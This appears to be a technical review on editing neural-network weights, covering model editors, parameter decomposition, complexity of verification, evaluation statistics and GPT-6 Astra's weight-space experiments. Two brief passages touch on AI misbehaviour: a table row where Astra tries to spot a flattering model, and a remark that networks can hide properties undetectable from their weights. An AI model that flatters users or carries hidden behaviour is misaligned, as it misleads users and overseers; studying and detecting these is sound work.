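Making a network larger lifts the limits that come from its size, but not all added weights have this effect. A LoRA adapter replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are new, smaller matrices. Because $W + BA$ has the same shape as $W$, editing $W$ directly could give the network any function that the adapter can, even if the adapter is stored in a separate file.

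A side branch that switches on only for certain inputs does add something. *ROSE* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) copies one MLP matrix of LLaVA-v1.5 7B, a model for images and text, and makes all edits to the copy. A gate compares each question with the stored edits. If the question is similar enough, the model mixes in the copy's output, and otherwise it uses the original matrix alone. After 1,000 edits on one benchmark, reliability was 95.2%, and locality was 100% for text and 88.4% for questions with images.

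The spanning argument also applies within the copy. ROSE keeps every new edit at right angles to the inputs of earlier ones, and each edit can use up two directions, one for the image and one for the text. If no two edits overlapped, the 11,008 available directions would run out after about 5,500 edits. Song and colleagues suggest discarding the less important directions when the space is nearly full, which would leave old edits less protected.

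Liu and colleagues list other designs of this kind, such as GRACE and SERAC, which combines an external memory with a small correcting model. Retrieval takes this approach furthest, because its store of text can grow without any change to the network.

All these designs need a way to decide when a stored edit applies. When Song and colleagues removed ROSE's gate, locality fell to 76.9% for text and 26.0% for questions with images. When the similarity threshold was too low, the edited copy interfered with unrelated questions, and when it was too high, the gate missed rephrasings of the edited question. A threshold of 0.96 worked best.

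## Can entangled features be separated and changed one at a time?

A network with plenty of spare capacity can still be hard to edit, because a fact or skill may depend on many weights that also have other functions. An editor could avoid this problem by splitting the weights into parts that each do one job and changing only the relevant part. Researchers have done this for a few behaviours in small language models.

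### How one fact spreads over millions of weights

Suppose a matrix stores its associations as a sum of rank-one parts,

$$W = \sum_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction that part $i$ reads from the input and $u_i$ is the direction it writes to the output. The number in row $a$ and column $b$ is then $\sum_i u_i[a]\,v_i[b]$, so nearly every association contributes to nearly every number. In an MLP matrix of Llama-2 7B, one association would occupy about 45 million numbers, each of which also helps to store all the others. Setting a single number to zero would disturb every association a little. Subtracting $u_1v_1^\top$ would remove the first part and leave the other parts exactly as they were.

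So the parts can remain separable even when they share individual weights extensively. Some interference would remain because $v_1$ may also respond to the keys of other facts, but this interference depends on how much the directions overlap, not on how many weights the parts share.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how mixed individual weights are. They set one weight to zero, found the words where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, only 0.4% of the sampled weights passed reliably.

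The evidence is less discouraging for larger units, such as MLP neurons and attention channels. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted how many of these components contribute to a single prediction. The usual count runs from 3,000 to 200,000, but it includes large contributions that cancel each other. In a 12-layer model that Oskin trained, eight components were enough to produce the same token when every other component at that position was set to zero. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion weights, the number was between 2 and 16. However, these components depend on others in earlier layers, and the whole chain makes up one to three percent of a model.

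### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layers using a noise-and-restore test called causal tracing. If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. They traced each fact separately, then tried to edit it at nine layers.

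Tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At ROME's default layer, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Those percentages overstate the case somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and fine-tuning, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing contributed most clearly when fine-tuning had to make the model give the right answer for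 a noisy subject, a task almost the same as tracing itself.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because a strong enough addition to the residual stream can outweigh the old answer wherever it came from. Oskin found that about a tenth of an added direction survives to the model's output if it is added before the second layer, and up to eight tenths if it is added in the last third of the layers. The surviving share depends on the architecture and not on which component the editor chooses, which fits the finding that the layer edited matters far more than the location of the fact.

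An editor may be able to add a new association without changing the weights that store existing ones. Oskin wrote one into a single spare neuron, using a key and value read from the weights. The target word rose from 578th to first among the model's predictions, and the loss on other text increased by 0.25%. A rank-one update that brought the target only into the top ten increased that loss forty times as much.

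This also weakens the common argument in interpretability research that a successful edit confirms where a behaviour is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that edits at unrelated locations can also change the behaviour. Finer localization may still be useful. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of whole layers. It reports better edit success, portability and locality than editors that rely on causal tracing, but somewhat lower fluency.

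An edit can override a fact without removing it. If the old association is still in the weights, the model may return to it when asked about the fact in a different way, as in the Dagobert example. Erasing dangerous knowledge therefore requires finding every place that stores it, which isn't necessary for just changing an answer.

### Representation shattering

Some facts belong to a larger structure, such as the order of the months, and editing one can damage the whole structure. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) studied this in a synthetic world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three different random orders around a ring. For each order, eight relations give an entity's neighbours one to four places away in either direction.

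A two-layer transformer trained on random walks through these facts recalled 94% to 99% of them, depending on the ring. It also correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that chained two relations in combinations absent from its training data. In a projection of its activations onto a plane, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

To measure damage, they recorded the distance between the representations of every pair of entities, in a table $D_\varnothing$ before the edit and $D_*$ after it:

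$$R(D_*) = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F}.$$

$R(D_*)$ is zero if every distance stays the same. Even when ROME corrected a fact the model had got wrong, recall of other facts fell by about 22 percentage points on average. Across these edits, $R(D_*)$ correlated closely with the loss of accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$).

Edits that replaced a correct fact with a false one did more damage the farther apart the two answers were on the ring. Moving the answer by one place lowered accuracy by about 2 points, two places by 67, and three by more than 75. The average $R(D_*)$ also rose with distance, from 1.8 to about 22 and then 26.

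Accuracy fell just as far on the other two rings as on the edited one. A false neighbour contradicts other facts about its own ring, so some loss there is expected, but the orders of the other two rings have nothing to do with the edited fact. The facts ROME was set to preserve even included some from one of those two rings.

Nishi and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to change the model's answers about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after a given one, so that eight months after January might become August, July or June instead of September. After 36 such edits, the further the false answers were from the true ones, the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test and the more distorted the ring of months in its activations was. Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, gave similar results.

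They attribute the fragility to the entangled, compressed way in which networks store facts, and not just to the task of editing. But the experiments don't fully separate the effects of storage from those of the editor. Editing in a more distant answer probably requires a larger change to the output vector, which causes more interference. The pattern also held for MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, but these methods, like ROME, write a change at a chosen location, and none is designed to move the rest of the ring along with the edited entity.

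### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition aims to recover the rank-one parts of a trained network. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reviews two earlier methods. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, split a network into components that each had as many parameters as the whole network, so it required a great deal of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, used rank-one parts and tested them by switching parts off at random. Both methods worked mainly on toy models.

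Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). It starts by writing each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_cV_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave over. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, as superposition requires.

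An auxiliary network then estimates how important each part is for each token of text. It gives part $c$ a value $g_c$ between 0 (the model can do without it here) and 1 (the model needs it). To check these estimates, the procedure multiplies each part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and multiplies $\Delta$ by any number between 0 and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top + m_\Delta\Delta.$$

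Needed parts stay on, and the others may be on, off or anywhere in between. Training adjusts the parts and the importance estimates together so that the network with $W'$ makes nearly the same predictions as the original. Other penalties keep the number of needed parts small and discourage parts that the model needs on many tokens. Without these penalties, the whole network could count as a single part.

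Switching off all the unneeded parts at once is too weak a test. A decomposition could pass it by having a separate part for every training example, which reproduces the right output there and is counted as unneeded everywhere else. This would reveal nothing about how the network works. Such a decomposition fails when some of its parts stay on for examples they were not made for, so VPD uses both random values of $m$ and values chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

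Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 were needed for any one token. Switching off unneeded parts at random raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, the loss the original model had after 27% of its training. Keeping only the parts with high estimated importance raised the loss to about 3.0.

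The decomposition is much less reliable when tested with a deliberate search for combinations of supposedly unneeded parts that change the model's predictions. After 20 steps, the predictions had diverged moderately from the original (a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions). After 320 steps the divergence was 40, so some of these combinations matter a great deal.

### The emoticon edit

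To test editing, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by putting the letter "o" after any colon that begins one. Colons and semicolons have many other uses, so the edit had to depend on context.

They found six parts in one MLP matrix of the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly to anything else, including the same character in other contexts. They chose one of the six and replaced its output direction $U_c$, leaving its input direction $V_c$ alone:

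$$W' = W - \left(U_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right)V_c^\top.$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the score of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign cancels the negative sign of this part's response to emoticons.

To measure side effects, they compared the edited and original models' predictions on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on tokens from the whole dataset where the part was not needed. They also trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" in the same places, with a penalty for changing other predictions. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but more in the dataset as a whole. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects in both.

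The edit worked, but ordinary training with enough data worked better. The comparison favoured LoRA in that it trained on examples selected using the decomposition, but it also favoured the manual edit, because Bushnaq and colleagues had deliberately chosen a behaviour with a few dedicated parts. Other behaviours are less simple. The model used 162 parts to predict a closing angle bracket after "< u", even after the researchers had pruned away everything they could.

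### Larger models and narrower targets

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, doubt that VPD works well on larger models. Their method, ASPD, ties each part of a matrix to one feature in the model's activations. It also trains the parts to reproduce that matrix's output, instead of only the network's final output.

They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, training on 2 billion tokens each time. They then chose a feature, removed the parts that affected it most, and divided the change in that feature by the change in all the others. The table shows the ratio of this score to the score from removing the same number of parts at random, so 1 is no better than chance. PD Transcoder is a simpler method related to ASPD.

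| Model | ASPD | PD Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

When Cao and colleagues targeted several features at once in Qwen-3-8B, ASPD scored 11.1 and VPD 0.8. But an edit with a good score can still change much more than its target. ASPD's score for single features in that model was 0.053 before the comparison with chance, so the change in the target was only about a twentieth of the change elsewhere. Cao and colleagues also tested VPD on single matrices in models it had not been designed around, and they removed parts, whereas the emoticon edit rewrote one. Their results make it doubtful that VPD will scale in its current form, but they don't contradict the emoticon result.

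Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version of the decomposition finds only the parts that matter for a chosen set of inputs, and puts everything else into one catch-all component per matrix. They trained it on ordinary text as well as the chosen inputs, which keeps the parts from interfering elsewhere. Extracting everything the 67-million-weight model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages, gave 1,638 parts and took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

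They also tried it on a 12-layer model with 85 million weights (not counting its embeddings). The model had memorized two lines that Python programmers nearly always write the same way, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 parts for these two lines. Deleting the parts specific to one line stopped the model from completing that line and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged.

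Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the output directions within two pairs of parts, rescaling them to match. The model now completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The decomposition had not been trained to allow such swaps, and these were the only two pairs they tried. When they ran the decomposition without ordinary text, deleting any of the parts had heavy side effects, so the swap's small side effects were at least partly due to the method. They still call it a relatively easy case, because both completions are short memorized sequences.

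### Need a correct decomposition exist, or be unique?

In general, a matrix has no unique decomposition into rank-one parts. Put the output directions of two parts side by side in a matrix $U$ and their input directions in $V$. For any invertible two-by-two matrix $R$,

$$UV^\top = (UR)\,(VR^{-\top})^\top,$$

so there are infinitely many other pairs with the same sum. The sparsity penalties rule out many of these. If the network uses the two original parts on different inputs, most other splits would need both parts on every input. But if it always uses them together, no data can tell the splits apart. An editor that wants to change the pair as a whole doesn't need to, since only the sum affects the network.

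Another ambiguity is how finely to divide. If several circuits read the same direction $v$ and write different ones, then

$$u_1v^\top + u_2v^\top = (u_1 + u_2)v^\top,$$

which is again a single rank-one part. An editor working with that part would change both circuits at once.

Two full decompositions of the 67-million-weight model from different random starts agreed only partly, with an average similarity of about 0.5 between matched directions (1 means identical). Targeted decompositions of the numpy and pandas lines agreed much better, especially on the input directions. The parts also depend on the target. The targeted method found 77 parts for these lines in the smaller model, while the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same inputs.

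A decomposition can also reproduce a network's behaviour but miss some of the mechanisms behind it. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the behaviour, the penalties encourage the method to keep one and drop the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with a deliberate backup, and their method missed many of the duplicate parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. If an editor deleted only the parts that the decomposition identified, the behaviour might survive.

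Whether a correct decomposition exists depends partly on how it is defined. The method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Superposition makes a strict definition hard to satisfy. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each shift some output by 1/64, half of them up and half down. The shifts cancel when all the parts are on, but switching off only the 500 that push down leaves a total shift of 500/64, or about 7.8. Under a strict definition that rules out such a shift, all 1,000 parts would count as needed, and the description would no longer be short.

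A decomposition used for editing only has to be accurate enough for the intended changes. The numpy and pandas swap worked without a unique or complete description of the network.

### Training networks that come apart more easily

A developer can also train a network to have less entangled weights from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand.

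The researchers trained sparse models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for an editor to check what else a change would affect.

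Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They found that concepts in more complex tasks were still spread over several components, and they suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a more recent testbed, has only five layers and a width of 256, and was trained on simple children's stories.

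Other designs restrict the network less and reduce its quality less. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) restricts what each unit can detect but not what it outputs. Each unit computes two values $A$ and $B$ between 0 and 1, then combines them as $AB$ ("both present") or $A(1-B)$ ("A without B"). One penalty pushes the values towards 0 or 1, and another keeps units from getting stuck at a constant. The model matched a conventional one in quality, and edits in its deeper layers were 50 to 184 times more local.

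Abstract concepts were still spread over many units. A further penalty on units that are active together reduced this spread, and one concept went from 562 units to one. The penalty also stops the network from reusing shared components, and Oskin has not yet measured whether this makes it worse at combining concepts in unfamiliar ways. Designs of this general kind can be much larger than the sparse models. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports training a model with 1.3 billion weights for about $640, while the dense comparison models cost under $300 in total.

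Two of the models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories, but one had about 98% of its weights forced to zero. In that model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a reliable description, compared with 1.5% in the dense model. Much of the mixing in individual weights therefore results from how developers train networks, and the architecture doesn't require it. The numpy and pandas edits, which were made in a dense model, show that this mixing is also not much of an obstacle to an editor that can find the right parts.

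The overlap between parts is harder to remove because it is a property of the trained weights, and an editor could reduce it only by rewriting much of the network. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser lowered the model's ability when its size was fixed, so even a perfect editor might have to choose between a network that is easier to change and one that is more capable.

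## How hard is it to find the right edit and check it?

Even when a network is large enough to accommodate a suitable edit, the edit may be too hard to find or check. To change a model's answer about which university Watts Humphrey attended, an editor has to find a weight change that produces the new answer, predict its other effects, and confirm that nothing else broke. Theorists have proved that each of these tasks is intractable in the worst case. In practice, finding an edit is often quick, but confirming that it did no harm can take far more work.

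Most of the proofs show that a problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem). No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which few theorists expect.

### Finding a change that works

*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output. It proves that, given $n$ data points and $k$ neurons, it is NP-hard to decide whether any setting of the weights fits every point exactly, even when each input is only two numbers. In the proof, groups of data points force the network to form ridges that can lie in only a few directions, and each direction stands for a choice in a logic puzzle. The network can fit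 all the points only if the puzzle has a solution.

The result also applies to editing. Suppose a network's weights are all zero, the requested edits are the data points, and there is no old behaviour to preserve. An editor that always found a successful edit, or correctly reported that none exists, would solve the fitting problem. So unless P = NP, no fast editor can handle every request.

The theorem applies only when there are fewer neurons than data points. With at least as many neurons as points, a network of this kind can fit any data exactly, as long as no input appears with two different labels.

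Editing several layers at once is harder because the equations are no longer linear in the unknown weights. If an editor may change the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ in successive layers, the output contains products such as $w_2w_1x$. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) covers networks without non-linear functions, where each weight may vary within a small range. For these networks, deciding whether some permitted weights and some permitted input produce a specified output is as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations in real numbers. ROME avoids products of unknown weights by changing only one matrix.

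Wurm also discusses repair, which means fixing a network's failure to meet one requirement without making it fail the others. Wurm's initial classification places this problem a level higher still, because the same change to the weights must work for every input.

### Predicting what else will change

We could predict an edit's side effects if we knew which neurons produce which behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many versions of the search for these neurons in multilayer perceptrons by their computational complexity. A circuit here is a subset of the network's neurons. The table gives some of the results, where $u$ and $k$ are limits on the number of neurons.

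| Question about the network | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Can some circuit of at most $u$ neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Does removing some set of at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Polynomial | Open |

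A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a computer can also check its solutions quickly. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ covers questions of the form "is there a circuit that works for every input?", which theorists believe to be even harder. The first three questions are hard even for shallow networks. For the first two, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a set of neurons close to the smallest possible size.

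It is easy to find some circuit that reproduces the network's output for a given input, along with one neuron that the circuit can't do without. An editor deletes neurons one after another until the output changes, then restores the last one. The remaining circuit may contain many superfluous neurons, and in the full network another circuit may take over when the editor removes the critical neuron. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding methods succeed at something like this easier task. Some of these methods need little computation. The computation needed by the one in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it examines.

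For a change to one matrix, an editor can predict part of the damage without finding any circuit. With $C = KK^\top$ as before, the total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys is

$$\sum_j \|\Delta W k_j\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^\top\right).$$

This is easy to compute, but it doesn't show which answers will change, because later layers may amplify a disturbance or absorb it.

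### Proving that nothing else changed

Verifying a network means checking that it satisfies a requirement on every permitted input. A violation is an input that meets one set of linear constraints and produces an output that meets another. Sälzer and Lange proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even those with one hidden layer and one output. They also corrected errors in an earlier proof.

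The difficulty comes from the number of possible activation patterns. For any one pattern, which specifies which ReLU neurons are active and which output zero, the network is linear and a computer can search for a violation quickly. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ such patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, the problem takes polynomial time. Making the network narrow doesn't help, since *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains coNP-complete for networks three neurons wide.

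Perfect locality requires the old and edited networks to agree on every input outside the edit's scope. Even when no inputs are excluded, deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is coNP-complete, according to Wurm.

Verification tools do much better than these results might suggest. The leading ones calculate upper and lower bounds for every neuron, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid progress in the size of network they can handle. Still, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues call verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). A typical task in the competition is to prove that a classifier's answer for one image stays the same under any small change to the pixels.

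Rounding complicates even these proofs. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the software version used to run each network, because a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one system but not another.

Language models pose a further problem because nobody has a formal specification of the behaviour unrelated to the edit. Linear constraints can describe small changes to an image, but they can't describe every way of asking where Oscar Wilde studied.

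### Worst cases and ordinary networks

A hardness theorem rules out fast algorithms that succeed on every case, including data that encode logic puzzles, but developers don't need to solve those cases. They train networks with billions of weights by gradient descent, even though fitting is NP-hard for networks with only a handful of neurons per puzzle clause. They accept a small error instead of demanding the best fit, and they use networks large enough to have many good settings of the weights. Both choices also make it easier to find an edit.

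Networks that nobody designed to be hard may still be hard. One way to test this is smoothed analysis, which means adding a little random noise to a hard case and checking whether it stays hard. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) does this for learning. Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that adding random noise to every weight doesn't make exact verification easy. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi (2020) found that most two-layer networks with random weights are hard to learn if the algorithm must cope with every distribution of inputs. So random-looking weights aren't enough to explain why training works so well, and the structure of real data probably matters too.

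Trained networks may have internal structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often find different circuits, and these often fail on new inputs.

Shortcuts that work in typical cases also help much more with finding an edit than with showing that it has no side effects. One run of the edited model shows whether it gives the new answer, but a shortcut that finds no side effects may have missed some on inputs it didn't try. Under standard assumptions, cryptographers can even construct networks with a property that no efficient algorithm can detect from the weights.

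### Keeping earlier edits

Sequential editing resembles continual learning, in which a network should learn one task after another without forgetting any. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) defines an optimal learner as one whose weights always meet a chosen standard on every task so far. It states that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets of acceptable weights include all polytopes (flat-sided shapes) or all tropical hypersurfaces, which are also built from flat pieces.

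The polytope part of this theorem looks wrong. The example given is linear regression with a limit on each error, where linear inequalities define the acceptable weights. Finding weights that satisfy two such sets of inequalities is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. The conclusion still holds for ReLU networks, because Froese and Hertrich proved that fitting even a single task is NP-hard, but the difficulty there comes from fitting the data, not from learning tasks in sequence.

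Knoblauch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an optimal learner must remember enough to reconstruct every distinct solution that past tasks have left open. Suppose a model has two weights, both currently 0.5, and a new task requires $\theta_1 - \theta_2 = 3$. If the earlier task required $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$, the weights should become $(2, -1)$. If it required $\theta_1 = 0.5$, they should become $(0.5, -2.5)$. The current weights are the same in both cases, so the learner needs a record of the earlier task to choose the right update.

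For edits to one matrix, such a record can be fairly compact. History-aware editors keep the matrix $K_pK_p^\top$, which is enough to test whether a later change preserves the earlier edits exactly. Its size doesn't grow with the number of edits.

### What the editor has to know

No editor can reliably insert a fact that it doesn't have and can't derive. If the fact is a random ten-digit serial number, an editor with no information about it has one chance in ten billion of writing the right one, however well it understands the network. The number contains about 33.2 bits of information, which must come from the request, the existing weights, other data or feedback. If each test can answer any yes-or-no question about the number, the editor needs 34 well-chosen tests to be sure of finding it. If a test can only check whether a complete guess is right, the editor needs about five billion tests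 on average.

If a fact follows from information the editor already has, inserting it takes computation but no further information. For example, the editor can calculate the product of two large numbers.

Feedback also matters for side effects, because an editor that writes a change without running the network has to predict errors that training would measure and correct. In principle, an editor with enough computing power could predict them, since the weights determine the output for every prompt. But even an editor that understood the network perfectly would need outside information about which prompts users will send and which old answers they want to keep.

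### How many questions does a check need?

Without a proof, the usual check is to put the same questions to the old and new models and compare their scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that only flips matter, meaning questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If a share $p$ of answers flip and accuracy really falls by $\delta$, the number of questions needed to detect the fall is about

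$$N \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,p}{\delta^2}.$$

For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, $z_\alpha = 1.645$ and $z_\beta = 0.842$. With 10% of answers flipping, a one-point drop requires

$$N \approx \frac{6.18 \times 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 6{,}200$$

questions. About 620 answers would flip, 341 for the worse and 279 for the better. The net loss of 62 is about two and a half times the typical chance fluctuation of $\sqrt{620} \approx 25$.

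A flip rate of 10% is realistic for a model that has changed throughout. When Kübler and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.1 8B with lower numerical precision, between 4% and 13% of answers flipped. Rerunning the unchanged model flipped 1.3%, because of rounding. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses a similar formula with different assumptions and calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. Detecting a one-point difference takes nine times as many, or about 8,700.

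The table applies the first formula to other cases, with the same 80% chance of detection.

| Drop in accuracy | Conditions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Same questions for both models, 10% flips | 6,200 |
| 1 point | Different questions for each model, accuracy near 50% | 31,000 per model |
| 1 point | Same questions, 10% flips, corrected for 10,000 tests | 28,000 |
| 0.1 points | Same questions, 10% flips | 620,000 |
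| 0.001 points | Same questions, 1.3% flips | 800 million |

The last row applies to long sequences of edits. If 10,000 edits together lower accuracy by ten points, each lowers it by 0.001 points on average, which is too little for any practical test to detect. Testing after every edit would also produce about 500 false alarms if all the edits were harmless and each test had a 5% error rate. The correction in the third row prevents this by requiring much stronger evidence from each test. Such corrections also matter in ordinary model comparisons. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are no longer significant after correction.

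Testing in batches takes far fewer questions. Testing once after every 1,000 edits, with a correction for running ten tests, would take about 117,000 questions in total and would usually catch a loss of one point per batch. But a failed test doesn't show which of the 1,000 edits caused the loss.

An average can also hide a small area of severe damage. If an edit ruins the answers to one question in 10,000, a random sample of 6,200 questions has a 54% chance of including none of those questions. To be 95% confident that the damage affects fewer than one in 10,000, a tester needs to try about 30,000 questions and find no change in any of them. The questions must also be independent, so ten paraphrases of one question don't count as ten tests. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the dependence between questions tripled the margin of error, which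 is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions.

Choosing the questions well makes it possible to check an edit with fewer of them. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on a test of 12,032 questions, and the results for 5,604 of them never changed. Leaving out such stable questions nearly halved the test, which still caught most of the results that flipped when the model ran at lower precision. Leaving them out is riskier when testing weight edits, because an edit can change a confident answer whose key overlaps with the edited one. A tester should therefore add questions about subjects with similar keys.

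An editor can also choose edits that are easier to check, such as writing the new fact into a spare neuron meant to respond only to Watts Humphrey. When the neuron is off, the edited network gives the same output as the old one, so the tester only has to find out what else turns the neuron on. The tester can do this by recording the neuron's activity on ordinary text, without writing questions or marking answers.

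## What have language models achieved as weight editors?

Most of the editors described so far apply a fixed formula to one kind of request. A language model can instead inspect a network, form a hypothesis about a fault, change some weights and test the result. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described eight experiments in which GPT-6 Astra worked on other networks' weights, which they call weight-space programming. In the best-known experiment, Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Most of that rise came from stopping the model from repeating itself, and other researchers soon found simpler ways to reach a similar score.

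### Eight experiments with GPT-6 Astra

In some experiments, Astra received the weights as text and had to answer in a single reply, without tools. In others, it wrote Python programs to analyse or change the weights, and in a few it could also run the network. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the study presents these different techniques as one. The table combines Honnibal's list of conditions with the trial counts from Maier (2026), *Weight-Space Programming*. PPO is a standard algorithm for training a network by reward.

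| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Weights as text | 4 of 4 right | None |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Weights as text | 3 of 3 right | None |
| Name a text model's training language | 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 attempts right, on three models | One in three by chance |
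| Repair a driving network | 172,000 | Weights as text, one recorded failure | 1,024 successes in 1,024 episodes | 0 in 256 before the edit |
| Write networks for three games | 20,000 | A single reply, no test runs | Better than PPO at one game | PPO after 500 million steps |
| Write a network for 9×9 Go | 1.5 million | Python, 50 requests to run it | Won 70–79% of games | PPO network of the same size |
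| Find the flattering model in a pair | 270 million | Python, weights only | Failed in 4 of 4 attempts | One in two by chance |
| The same task | 270 million | Python, attention patterns on chosen texts | 3 of 3 right | One in two by chance |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 800 million | Python, 50 requests to run it | 48.1% | 7.9% before the edit |
| Improve Gemma 3 270M at maths | 270 million | Python, 50 requests to run it | At most 7.7% | 6.8% before the edit |

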